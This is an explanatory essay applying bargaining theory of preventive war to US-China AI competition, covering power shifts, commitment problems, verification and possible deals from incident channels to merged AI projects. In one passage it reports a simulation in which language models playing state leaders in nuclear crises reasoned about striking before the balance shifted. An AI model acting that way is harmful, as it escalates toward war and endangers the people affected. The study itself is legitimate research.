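# Shifting power and the time window for rival AI powers to bind themselves or merge

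## What rival AI powers could agree on, and why timing matters

Advanced artificial intelligence may change the balance of power between states, possibly within a few years. Researchers in international relations and AI policy ask whether rivals, nearly always the United States and China, could settle the terms of that change in advance. The agreements they discuss range from a hotline for reporting accidents to a merger of two countries' AI programmes under joint control. Writers since Thucydides have counted uneven growth in states' power among the causes of war. In modern bargaining theory, the reason is that a state that expects to weaken may prefer to fight now, because nothing will hold its rival to today's promises once the rival is stronger.

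Suppose country A's AI models are about eight months ahead of country B's, and A has several times as many of the chips that train them. A's planners expect the gap to reach two years by 2028. B offers a treaty that would put inspectors in both countries' data centres and split equally whatever wealth and military power AI brings. A's foreign ministry likes the offer, since the planners could be wrong. Its defence ministry objects to giving up half when A may be able to dictate terms in two years. Officials in B use the same forecast to argue that B should disable A's data centres now if A rejects the treaty, because B can pressure A with threats today but may not be able to in 2028. If both governments sign, their inspectors will have to tell a permitted training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) from a forbidden one, with methods that nobody has tried on a rival.

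A's defence ministry has real counterparts. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, estimates in *2028* (2026) that American systems are "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. It urges Washington to tighten export controls on chips and to stop Chinese labs from copying US models by training on their outputs, and it thinks these steps could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic supports safety talks with China but expects them to go best if the US has a large lead. The company stands to gain from the policies it recommends, and the newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses it of unfounded confidence. Even if the forecast is wrong, the essay is good evidence of how a leader that expects to pull ahead thinks about negotiating.

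### Rising and declining powers

A rising power is the side whose relative power is likely to grow, whether or not it is stronger today. A declining power is the side whose relative power is likely to shrink, even if its absolute power grows. For example, a country is declining if its AI improves tenfold while its rival's improves a hundredfold.

In the classic case of power transition theory, which Organski and Kugler set out in 1980, a weaker challenger catches up with the dominant state. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) simulates nuclear crises of this kind, with language models playing the leaders of a declining hegemon and a rising power with weaker conventional forces. In every power-transition game, the models reasoned about acting before the balance shifted. This is weak support for the theory, because the models were explicitly told that the opportunity might not come again.

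The leading power in AI may also be the rising one. Its systems help build the next generation, and the side with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) therefore allows that a small initial lead could compound into a much larger one. Anthropic makes the same argument and cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If the lead does compound, the United States is both the leader and the rising power, while China's relative power declines even as its models improve every month.

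When a challenger is catching up, the leader has a reason to strike and, as the stronger side, the means to do it. When the leader is pulling ahead, the challenger has the reason to strike but is already weaker. It has more to gain from a settlement and less to offer in return.

The evidence on which power is rising is mixed. The German broadcaster DW describes China as having gone from up to five years behind the United States to a few months behind, which would make China the rising power. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster across its economy and security services. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) would not by itself make a state dominant, since the state would still need to apply it cost-effectively.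 CNAS also doubts that AGI is the guiding goal in China that it is in Silicon Valley. Two governments could easily read this evidence differently and each conclude that its own position will improve with time.

### Lead, takeoff speed and decisive advantage

A lead is how far ahead one side's AI is, measured by the time the other side needs to reach the same level. In spring 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), calculated the US lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested up to then. CAISI used a method from exam scoring that treats models as students and test tasks as questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. After fitting these values to the results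 of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only about two months behind.

CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's because CAISI fixed its list of tests beforehand and included some that are not public, though CAISI is an agency of one of the two rivals. The figure has two limits that matter for bargaining. It covers only released models, and a government deciding whether to wait cares at least as much about unreleased ones. It also measures how long ago American models were at the Chinese model's current level. China will take the same time to reach today's American level only if it moves at the pace the Americans did.

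Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability grows once AI does much of the work of improving AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a loop in which AI helps with AI research and engineering, and perhaps with making chips, which yields AI that is better at all of these. They see early signs of it in the coding agents that AI engineers now rely on. In a slow takeoff, states have time to adjust. In a fast one, often called an intelligence explosion, AI passes quickly from human level to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. More than half the participants in a 2023 survey of AI experts gave at least a 50% chance that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement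 and production. An eight-month lead over a rival might amount to one generation of products in a slow takeoff but be decisive in a fast one.

A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority large enough that no rival or coalition can constrain its holder. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will provide one, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it finds acceptable, and that requires a set of demanding technical conditions to hold at once. They worry, however, that a foreign government may be tempted to act merely because it believes that the United States is on course for such an advantage and might use it to end that government's existence. The bargaining problem therefore remains even if the advantage turns out to be impossible.

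### The possible deals, from shallow to deep

The deals below are ordered roughly by how much a side would lose if its rival cheated or if the side itself wanted to leave, starting with the least.

1. An incident channel, through which each government tells the other about AI accidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two presidents settled on one in September. It limits nobody's AI programme.

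2. Advance warning of large training runs. Each side would announce any run above an agreed size before starting it. The run still goes ahead, and what the announcer gives up is secrecy about its timing and scale. A rival could use that information to stay calm or to choose a target.

3. Limits on computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while leaving current applications in use. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues have sketched a related plan. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it rests on a verified US-China ban on runaway intelligence explosions and puts off superintelligence until 2040. Rendall and colleagues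 point out that better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so a cap on chips buys time and does not settle the matter.

4. A fixed division of future resources. The two sides agree now on shares of whatever AI later makes available, however the race turns out. The signatories need not slow down at all, but the promise falls due exactly when one of them may be strong enough to ignore it.

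5. A joint AI project. Some writers would concentrate advanced AI research in an international monopoly, on the model of the American plans of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Both sides would then work from the same frontier, and neither would have a separate lead to protect.

6. Full merger. In a merger, rivals put AI projects, forces or authority under joint control so that neither can withdraw its share at will. A joint laboratory whose members can each go home with a copy of the model falls short of this. The proposals here are tentative. A reader's comment on the forum post *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that the two countries build a single "consensus" superintelligence, an idea that carries no official weight. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), the research group describes a more gradual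 route. The two powers would centralise functions they now duplicate until each depended on the other, much as the early members of the European Union handed over trade policy and then, in many cases, their currencies.

Other agreements fall outside this scale. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement covers how AI is used but does not limit the race to build it.

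Forethought's numerical example of dividing future resources shows most plainly why timing matters. In it, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1, and both governments think the odds are even. Each cares about the order of magnitude of what it holds, so going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Each would therefore value the gamble the same as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units, whereas an even split would give each 5,000.

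If one side's chance of winning, *p*, rises above a half, that side values the gamble at 10,000ᵖ units on the same assumptions. At *p* = 0.9 this is about 4,000 units, so an even split still suits both sides. Above roughly 0.92 it no longer suits the favourite. At 0.99 the favourite would hold out for more than 9,100 of the 10,000 units. The other side would still do better to accept the remainder, because its own gamble is by then worth barely more than one unit. Some deal always suits both sides in this model, but as the favourite's chance rises over time, it stops being willing to split equally and loses most of what it could gain from any deal.

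Two assumptions in Forethought's model make a deal easier to reach. The first is that governments value each extra unit less than the one before. A government that valued every unit equally would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units and narrowly prefer it to an equal split. The second is that the two sides agree on the odds. If each put its own chance of winning at 95%, each would demand about 6,300 of the 10,000 units, and no division could satisfy both.

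### Three claims to test

The first claim is that the rising power will not bind itself. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that at the November 2026 APEC summit, Trump called the United States the world leader in the field and said "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He had agreed to the incident channel two months earlier, and in the same speech he urged care with the technology's "bad elements". Accepting the shallowest deal while refusing deeper ones fits the claim, but it could also reflect one president's distaste for international regulation.

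The second claim is that the declining power may launch a preventive war, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. Specialists disagree widely about how likely this is. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. Rendall and colleagues list reasons for doubt, including that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and that both leading AI states have nuclear weapons. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as Washington did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see a rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion.

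The third claim concerns the window, the period when both sides would accept a binding deal and could check that the other was keeping it. A deal is easiest to accept while nobody knows who will win, and Forethought concludes that such deals happen "early, or never". Verification takes time to build, however, and the policy analysts Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect both countries to need a long time to reach binding and verifiable agreements. If it becomes clear who will win before verification is ready, there is no window. Anthropic, meanwhile, calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, so it would use the time to pull ahead, while Forethought would use it to sign a deal.

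### Companies build the systems, governments sign the deals

The discussion so far treats the United States and China as single actors, but private companies build most of the AI systems involved. Patell and Guest think this simplification is less harmful than it seems. Governments buy from the companies, and these ties may grow closer. In 2025, the Pentagon made awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals may also see a link between a company and its government where little exists. After AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

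The split matters more for the deals themselves. Lee and Hedlin (October 2026) point out that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September sets no reporting deadlines. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies, with no central body for AI safety. So even the incident channel, the least demanding item on the list, depends for now on companies choosing to tell their own governments what went wrong.

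## How an expected shift in power can cause war

War destroys lives and wealth, so both sides would be better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement the fighting would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational leaders from doing so. Much of the later theory of preventive war builds on his answer, as do arguments that a race to build superintelligence could end in an attack.

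### Why a deal should exist

In one of Fearon's examples, two states are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each state, so neither will accept less than that, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B the fractions *a* and *b* of the stake, both prefer a settlement to war when A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this bargaining range is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war.

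A lopsided balance of power shifts the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, but does not eliminate it. If A would win nine times out of ten at the same cost, it will accept no less than $70, and B is better off conceding that much than fighting. On this theory, even an enormous lead in AI would get its holder better terms but would not by itself cause a war.

Even if supremacy in AI is a prize that can't be divided, rivals could draw lots for it instead of fighting. Powell makes this argument about all indivisible prizes in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). If the odds in the lottery match the odds in the war, each side has the same chance of the prize and neither suffers the losses of fighting. (According to Fearon, Mafia bosses have apparently shared out construction contracts this way.) But the loser of the draw can still go to war.

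Leaders can also miss the bargaining range because they lack information. If each of Fearon's two states is sure of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 satisfies both. Talks may not correct this, since each side gains by exaggerating its strength. Such mistakes are easy to make about AI. Satellites can find a data centre and give a rough idea of its size, but they cannot show which models it is running. Better intelligence would help with this problem but would not remove the commitment problem, which can lead to war even between states that know everything about each other and agree on the odds.

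### The condition for an attack

In Fearon's account of preventive war, two sides bargain over many periods, which one can think of as years. The stake is whatever they dispute, such as territory, trade terms or influence over other countries.

- In every period, the two sides divide a stake worth 1.
- Both sides value a payoff next period at *d* times the same payoff now, where *d* is between 0 and 1. The whole stream of future stakes is therefore worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*).
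- The rising power would win a war in the first period with probability *p*₁. From the second period on, its chance is *p*₂, which is higher.
- The winner takes the whole stake for good. War costs the declining power *k* per period, or *k*/(1 − *d*) in total, which Fearon writes as a single one-off cost.
- In each period, the rising power proposes a split, and the declining power accepts it or goes to war.

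In the second period, when the shift is over, war would be worth (1 − *p*₂ − *k*)/(1 − *d*) to the declining power. The rising power knows this and offers just enough to match it, so peace from then on is worth the same amount to the declining power.

In the first period, the declining power is still relatively strong, and war is worth (1 − *p*₁ − *k*)/(1 − *d*) to it. The most generous thing the rising power can do is hand over the whole stake for that period, which is worth 1. After that comes the second-period outcome, discounted by *d*. The declining power therefore attacks if

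(1 − *p*₁ − *k*)/(1 − *d*) > 1 + *d*(1 − *p*₂ − *k*)/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and cancelling terms gives

*d*·*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *k*(1 − *d*).

Roughly, the declining power attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power relative to its cost of war. The formula holds unless 1 − *p*₂ − *k* is negative. In that case, the declining power would rather accept nothing in the second period than fight, so the rising power takes that period's whole stake. Peace is then worth at most 1 to the declining power, which attacks if war in the first period is worth more than 1.

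Fearon stresses that the declining power in this model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not a later invasion. In his example of the 1991 Gulf War, if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States next, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a very hard bargain. By the same logic, officials in Beijing could see a reason to attack if they expected an American lead in AI to let Washington dictate terms over Taiwan or trade, even if they did not believe that American forces would ever land in China.

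The declining power also has a commitment problem. If it could bind itself now to fight later rather than give in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not weaken, and it would have no reason to attack today. But everyone can see that it will prefer to give in when the time comes.

### A worked example

Suppose *d* = 0.9, *k* = 0.2, and the rising power's chance of winning increases from 0.5 to 0.9. The whole stream of stakes is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

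War now is worth (1 − 0.5 − 0.2)/0.1 = 3.0 to the declining power. After the shift, war would be worth (1 − 0.9 − 0.2)/0.1 = −1.0, so the declining power would accept any terms and the rising power would take the whole stake. The most the declining power can get from peace is therefore the whole stake in the first period and nothing afterwards, which is worth 1.0. War now is worth more than that, so the declining power attacks.

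If war also costs the rising power 0.2 per period, war is worth 3.0 to each side, and together they lose 4 of the 10. Any permanent split that gave each side between 0.3 and 0.7 of the stake would have been better for both, as in the $100 example. The rising power would sign such a split in the first period, but nobody could make it honour the terms in the second. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem, in which both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

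If the same shift takes five periods instead of one, the rising power can keep the peace by making a transfer to the declining power in each period. The transfer must equal the declining power's current value for war minus the discounted value of war next period. In the first period, that is 3.0 − 0.9 × 2.3 = 0.93.

| Period | Rising power's chance of winning | Value of war to the declining power | Share of the stake it must receive |
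|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 2.3 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.84 | below zero | 0 |
| 6 | 0.90 | below zero | 0 |

No share is above 1, so the rising power can hand over each one and peace holds. Over the whole future it keeps 7 of the 10, compared with 3 from war. But for three periods it has to give more than nine-tenths of the stake to a rival that is losing ground, which a government would probably struggle to justify to its voters. A slightly faster shift would also break the peace. If the rising power's chance of winning reached 0.58 in the second period instead of 0.57, it would have to give up 1.02 in the first, more than the whole stake.

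### How large a shift is too large

Fearon's model puts the declining power at a disadvantage because the rising power makes all the offers and so keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. If the declining power made the offers in the one-jump example instead, then after the shift it would give the rising power what war is worth to that power (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 of the stake) and keep 0.3. Peace would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to the declining power, more than the 3.0 it could get from war, so it would not attack.

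Powell gives a condition that does not depend on who makes the offers. Let *M*ᵣ(*t*) be the value that the rising power can secure for itself by fighting in period *t*, let *M*ₛ(*t*) be the same for the declining power, and let *B* be the value of the whole stream of stakes. The rising power cannot credibly promise to accept less in the next period than it could get by fighting then. So the most it can offer in total is *B* − *d*·*M*ᵣ(*t*+1), and if the declining power can secure more than that by fighting now, it fights. Rearranged, the condition is

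*d*·*M*ᵣ(*t*+1) − *M*ᵣ(*t*) > *B* − [*M*ᵣ(*t*) + *M*ₛ(*t*)].

The left side is the shift in power, measured by how much more the rising power can secure by fighting next period than by fighting now. The right side is the bargaining surplus, or what the two sides save by not fighting. In the one-jump example, the shift is 0.9 × 7 − 3 = 3.3 and the surplus is 10 − 6 = 4. The shift is smaller than the surplus, so the condition fails, and whether war occurs depends on which side can dictate terms after the shift. If each side lost only 0.1 per period from war, the shift would be 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2 and the surplus would be 2, and the declining power would attack no matter which side made the offers.

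For AI, Fearon's harsher version may be closer to the truth, since a state with a decisive strategic advantage would presumably make the offers.

Powell shows that the same condition explains different kinds of war. Suppose that war destroys a fifth of the stake and that both sides care nearly as much about the future as the present. Peace then breaks down if one side's chance of winning rises by more than 0.2/0.8, or 25 percentage points, in one step. Economic growth or a new weapon could cause such a shift. So could continuing to negotiate when striking first gives a large advantage, because a state that keeps talking lets its rival strike first. Theorists call a war that starts this way pre-emptive. A concession could also cause the shift, as when a state gives up high ground such as the Golan Heights.

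In two of Powell's other models, states go to war without any shift in power between them. In one, the faction in power prefers to fight because victory makes it more likely to stay in office, although the country as a whole would gain from a settlement. In the other, a state has to spend heavily in every period to deter its rival, and it fights once it expects deterring the rival forever to cost more than trying to remove it. An AI race that both governments found ruinously expensive could push them toward war in this second way even if neither was pulling ahead.

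The historical evidence is harder to interpret than the algebra. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia could in principle have promised not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He also notes that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands. Fear of decline probably made them more willing to risk war, but it is hard to show that it did more than that.

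Some wars do not fit Fearon's and Powell's models, in which a rising state wants to avoid war because time is on its side. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that Germany and Japan were weak and rising states when they went to war in the 1930s and 1940s. So a government pulling ahead in AI may not always be content to wait.

### Bargaining over the sources of power

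In the models so far, the shift in power is a given. In AI it comes from chips, data centres and researchers, which governments can restrict, trade or share. Why, then, would a rising power not give up some of its future strength to avoid an attack?

In Fearon's model, the rising power can gain by transferring away or limiting the sources of its strength. He sees something like this in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. In the worked example, the rising power gets a payoff of 3 if it jumps ahead and its rival attacks, and 7 if it slows down. It should therefore be willing to give up a good deal to have its own growth slowed, which is roughly what a cap on computing power would do.

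At first, the declining power can enforce the speed limit itself. Suppose the rising power breaks the limit in the second period and moves directly to a 0.9 chance of winning. War is still worth 2.3 to the declining power, more than the rising power can offer in one period, so the declining power attacks. The rising power can foresee this, so it keeps to the limit. But once its chance of winning passes 0.7, war is worth less to the declining power than a single period's stake. The rising power can then offer enough to prevent war and grow as fast as it likes. Forethought's conclusion that deals happen "early, or never" depends on the two sides not yet knowing who will win. Here, a deal has to come early even though both sides know exactly who is rising.

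In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) considers states that bargain over the source of power itself. In Powell's account of the argument, two states divide a territory, and each state's chance of winning a war depends on how much land it holds. As long as the odds change smoothly with the land, the states never fight, even though each concession makes the next demand larger and so seems to give a state reason to fight at the first one. The stronger side takes one slice after another, each small enough that its rival is just willing to give it up.

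War becomes possible if one side's chance of winning would jump, for instance because the next slice of territory it gains includes a mountain pass. In Fearon's model, even a small jump can be enough if the states are patient. Powell shows that this result depends on treating war as a one-time loss, which is negligible compared with the long future that patient states care about. If war instead destroys a fifth of the stake, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points, which Powell finds less plausible.

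Sudden jumps in power may be more plausible in AI. A thousand extra chips change little, so trading chips is like trading flat farmland. A model's weights, the file of numbers that stores what the model has learned, are more like a mountain pass, because a rival that obtains a copy gets the whole model at once. A training run that set off an intelligence explosion would also be a jump. Whether AI progress comes in such jumps is a question about takeoff speed.

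Governments have refused small concessions because they expected larger demands to follow. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Fearon says the Finns refused largely because they could not trust him not to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A government might similarly refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres for fear of what they might learn and demand next.

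### Shifts that a state can hide

Debs and Monteiro (2014) also challenge the standard account in *Known Unknowns*, arguing that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that governments choose to start. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, adds that economic growth rarely produces shifts so large and fast. If everyone can see the decision to start a programme, peace holds, because the government expects a rival to attack before the programme is finished and so never starts it. If a government can hide its programme, it may hope to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

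Suppose, using the numbers from the worked example, that the two sides currently split each period's stake equally, which is worth 5 to each if it lasts. One side thinks there is a probability *q* that the other is secretly about to jump to a 0.9 chance of winning a war. If that is true and the first side does nothing, it gets 0.5 this period and nothing afterwards. Waiting is therefore worth 5 − 4.5*q* to the first side and war is worth 3, so it attacks once *q* is above about 0.44. At *q* = 0.45, it attacks even though its suspicion is more likely to be wrong than right.

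This is encouraging for AI in one respect, because large data centres are hard to hide and a government that planned to win by building far more of them would alert its rival. But Debs and Monteiro's peaceful outcome also requires that the rising state be able to stop its rise. The American lead comes largely from companies competing for customers, so Washington could slow down in response to a Chinese threat only if it was willing and able to hold those companies back. Better algorithms are a further difficulty, because they can raise the performance of existing data centres without any change visible by satellite.

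More openness does not always prevent war. Powell points out that as Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in the 1930s, it grew more certain that it could not live with them. Some uncertainty remained when war came in 1939, but Britain knew more by then than it had when it was still making concessions. Similarly, if inspectors confirmed that a rival was a year from a decisive advantage, the other side could attack sooner. Openness helps most if it comes early enough for the rising power to change its plans.

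### Making an attack less rewarding

A rising power that cannot promise restraint may still be able to make an attack less worthwhile. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, study a rising power that decides whether to permanently remove a trade barrier. The barrier shrinks the stake that the two sides divide. If they go to war before the barrier is removed, it stays in place and the winner gets only the smaller stake.

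Suppose that in the one-jump example, a barrier leaves only a quarter of the stake. The whole stream is then worth 2.5 instead of 10, and the declining power does not attack because war is worth 0.5 × 2.5 − 2 = −0.75 to it. After the shift, the rising power removes the barrier and takes everything. It ends up with about 9.25, compared with 3 from a war over the full stake. The declining power ends up with nothing, which is worse for it than that war would have been. Liu and Wen call this outcome an "inefficient peace".

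For the barrier to prevent war, the shift must be large enough to threaten war, because otherwise the rising power would remove the barrier at the start. The barrier must also do enough damage to make war unattractive, and the rising power must prefer a temporarily smaller stake to fighting over the full one.

Liu and Wen use their model to explain trade relations between the United States and China. Until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, trade barriers kept the shared market small, so Washington had little to gain from a confrontation. Removing the barriers enlarged the market and sped up China's rise, and in 2018 the Trump administration began a trade war. Their "war" is mostly a tariff war, and the evidence for the mechanism is thin because it is a single case explained after the fact. They also list other changes that made confrontation more likely, including the end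 of the Cold War, during which China had been useful to Washington.

It is also doubtful that the mechanism carries over to AI. A government could make conquest less rewarding by leaving its best models largely unused in its economy. But this would do little to deter a rival that sabotages data centres because it fears domination, since that rival is not fighting for what it might capture.

### From decisive advantage to a case for war

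Superintelligence looks like the extreme case of this problem. A state that expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage cannot make its promises binding, because nobody will be able to punish it for breaking them. Its rival would have to depend on that state's goodwill to keep its own sovereignty. The rival might be happy to live with a superpower that shared its wealth and left others alone, but it cannot ensure that the other state would behave this way. Some people conclude that the rival has a strong, purely selfish case for going to war before the other state gains the advantage.

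The argument about promises is convincing unless some device binds the holder of power from within, such as an AI built to refuse certain orders. It leads to war only under several further assumptions.

An expected shift in power leads to war only if war is a reasonable option for the declining power today. In the worked example, a 0.9 chance of winning already lets the rising power take everything after the shift, so raising it to 1 changes neither side's choice. The declining power fights only if war now, given the current balance of power and the cost of fighting, is worth more to it than the most the rising power can hand over before the shift. With even odds, it stays at peace if war would cost it at least 0.4 per period, equivalent to the entire stake for four periods. If it has only a 30% chance of winning, a cost of 0.2 per period is enough to deter it. A challenger that is falling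 further behind a leader is likewise both weaker and declining, and a nuclear war would cost it far more than any of these amounts.

Another assumption is that the advantage will arrive. The calculation about secret programmes applies here too, with *q* as the chance that superintelligence gives the rival a decisive advantage. The threshold for attacking is 44% when war costs 0.2 per period, 67% at 0.3, and 89% at 0.4. A government that thought a decisive advantage slightly more likely than not would therefore attack at the lowest cost and wait at the other two, so a seemingly minor disagreement about the costs of war is enough to reverse the conclusion.

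The risk of war also depends on what the holder would do with its advantage. The argument shows that nobody could stop the holder from taking everything, but not that it would. If the declining power expected to keep a tenth of the stake afterwards, the 44% threshold would rise to 56%. If superintelligence made the total much larger, a small share of it might be worth more than everything the declining power has now. But a larger total would also raise the prize for a declining power that thought it could win the war and build superintelligence itself, so the effect on the risk of war could go in either direction.

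Finally, war settles the question for good in the models, but an attack on data centres may only delay the rival, because its researchers keep their knowledge. Suppose the declining power loses 2 in total by attacking, as in the worked example, and the attack preserves an equal split only until the shift happens anyway. Five periods of delay would barely make up for that loss. The delay would have to last nine periods for the attack to be better than a peaceful offer of the whole stake in the first period.

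Sabotage looks better than open war on these numbers. If the attacker lost a tenth as much through sabotage as through war, three periods of delay would be enough to justify it. This assumes the rival does not retaliate, but a rival that thought it was close to a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to.

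## Why the side pulling ahead might refuse to bind itself

The rising power in Fearon's model wants to bind itself but can't. But many people think a country that is pulling ahead in AI will turn down even a deal that both sides could enforce, because it will soon be able to dictate terms. Country A's defence ministry used this argument against an equal split with B.

A can bargain with the power it expects to gain as well as the power it has today, so signing early need not mean giving up its later rise for nothing. The argument assumes that A can bargain only with its current power.

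### Why an expected rise is no reason to wait

Suppose both governments think A has an 80% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. That figure already reflects what they know about A's chips, its researchers and the growth its planners forecast. A can therefore ask now for terms that reflect those odds, even if it is barely ahead today. If its lead then grows exactly as both governments were certain it would, the odds stay at 80%, because neither has learned anything new. The odds change only when something unexpected happens, which could hurt A as well as help it.

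Forethought assumes that rational governments with the same information take today's odds as their best estimate of tomorrow's. If they expected A's chance to be 90% next year, they should already put it at 90%. A quantity that behaves this way is called a martingale.

All of this depends on the deal being binding. If A can break the terms once it is strong enough, B will concede little in return for A's signature today, and A's expected rise creates the commitment problem that Fearon described.

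The state that is stronger today may even be the one more willing to make a deal. In Forethought's example, the winner of the race ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. What each side will accept depends only on its odds of winning, not on the 10 units it holds now. A state that was stronger today but had a 30% chance of winning would settle for 16 of the 10,000 units, while its weaker rival, with a 70% chance, would want at least 631.

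### The smallest share each side would accept

Because governments in this example care about orders of magnitude, the value of *r* units to them is log₁₀ *r*. Winning is then worth 4 and losing is worth 0, and a side with probability *p* of winning values the race at 4*p*. A guaranteed amount *x* is just as good when log₁₀ *x* = 4*p*, which means *x* = 10,000ᵖ. Dividing by the 10,000 units available gives the smallest acceptable share:

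smallest share = 10,000ᵖ⁻¹.

The rival's chance of winning is 1 − *p*, so the smallest share it would accept is 10,000⁻ᵖ. The surplus is what remains after each side gets its minimum.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Smallest share the favourite accepts | Smallest share the rival accepts | Surplus, out of 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 1% | 9,800 |
| 0.80 | 16% | 0.06% | 8,400 |
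| 0.90 | 40% | 0.03% | 6,000 |
| 0.92 | 48% | 0.02% | 5,200 |
| 0.95 | 63% | 0.02% | 3,700 |
| 0.99 | 91% | 0.01% | 900 |

Both sides would accept an even split as long as neither needs more than half, which holds when each side's chance of winning is between about 0.08 and 0.92.

Under a permanent freeze at today's level, a side keeps 10 units for good, which is worth log₁₀ 10 = 1. It prefers the freeze to a race only if 4*p* is below 1, that is, if its chance of winning is under 25%. The two sides' chances add up to 100%, so at least one side always refuses. A government that rejects a freeze may still be willing to share what AI brings.

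Forethought's example leaves out the main reason people propose freezes: the race may end in disaster for everyone. If disaster left each side with 1 unit, at even odds both would choose the freeze only if they thought disaster was at least 50% likely. Extinction would be worse than that, so a government that took the risk of extinction seriously would accept a freeze at a lower probability.

### Why early deals beat late ones

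A deal between A and B is like insurance, because each side gives up its chance of taking everything in return for protection against losing everything. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Similarly, as it becomes clearer whether A or B will win, there is less risk left to insure.

Suppose the odds are even today and next year's news will make one side a 90% favourite. The surplus is 9,800 units now and will fall to about 6,000 whichever side the news favours. The surplus also shrinks on average if A is already ahead. If A's chance is 80%, the surplus is about 8,400. If the news is equally likely to move A's chance to 70% or 90%, the surplus will become about 9,350 or 6,000, an average of about 7,700. The average is lower because the surplus grows less when the odds move towards even than it shrinks when they move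 the same distance away.

The side that is ahead may still want to wait. Suppose that whenever the two sides sign, each gets the least it would accept plus half of what is left over. If they sign today, A, with its 80% chance, would get about 5,790 units and B would get 4,210. If they wait for the news, A would get either 5,310 or 6,990, which it values the same as a sure 6,090. B values waiting the same as a sure 3,760 or so. A would therefore rather wait, while B would rather sign now.

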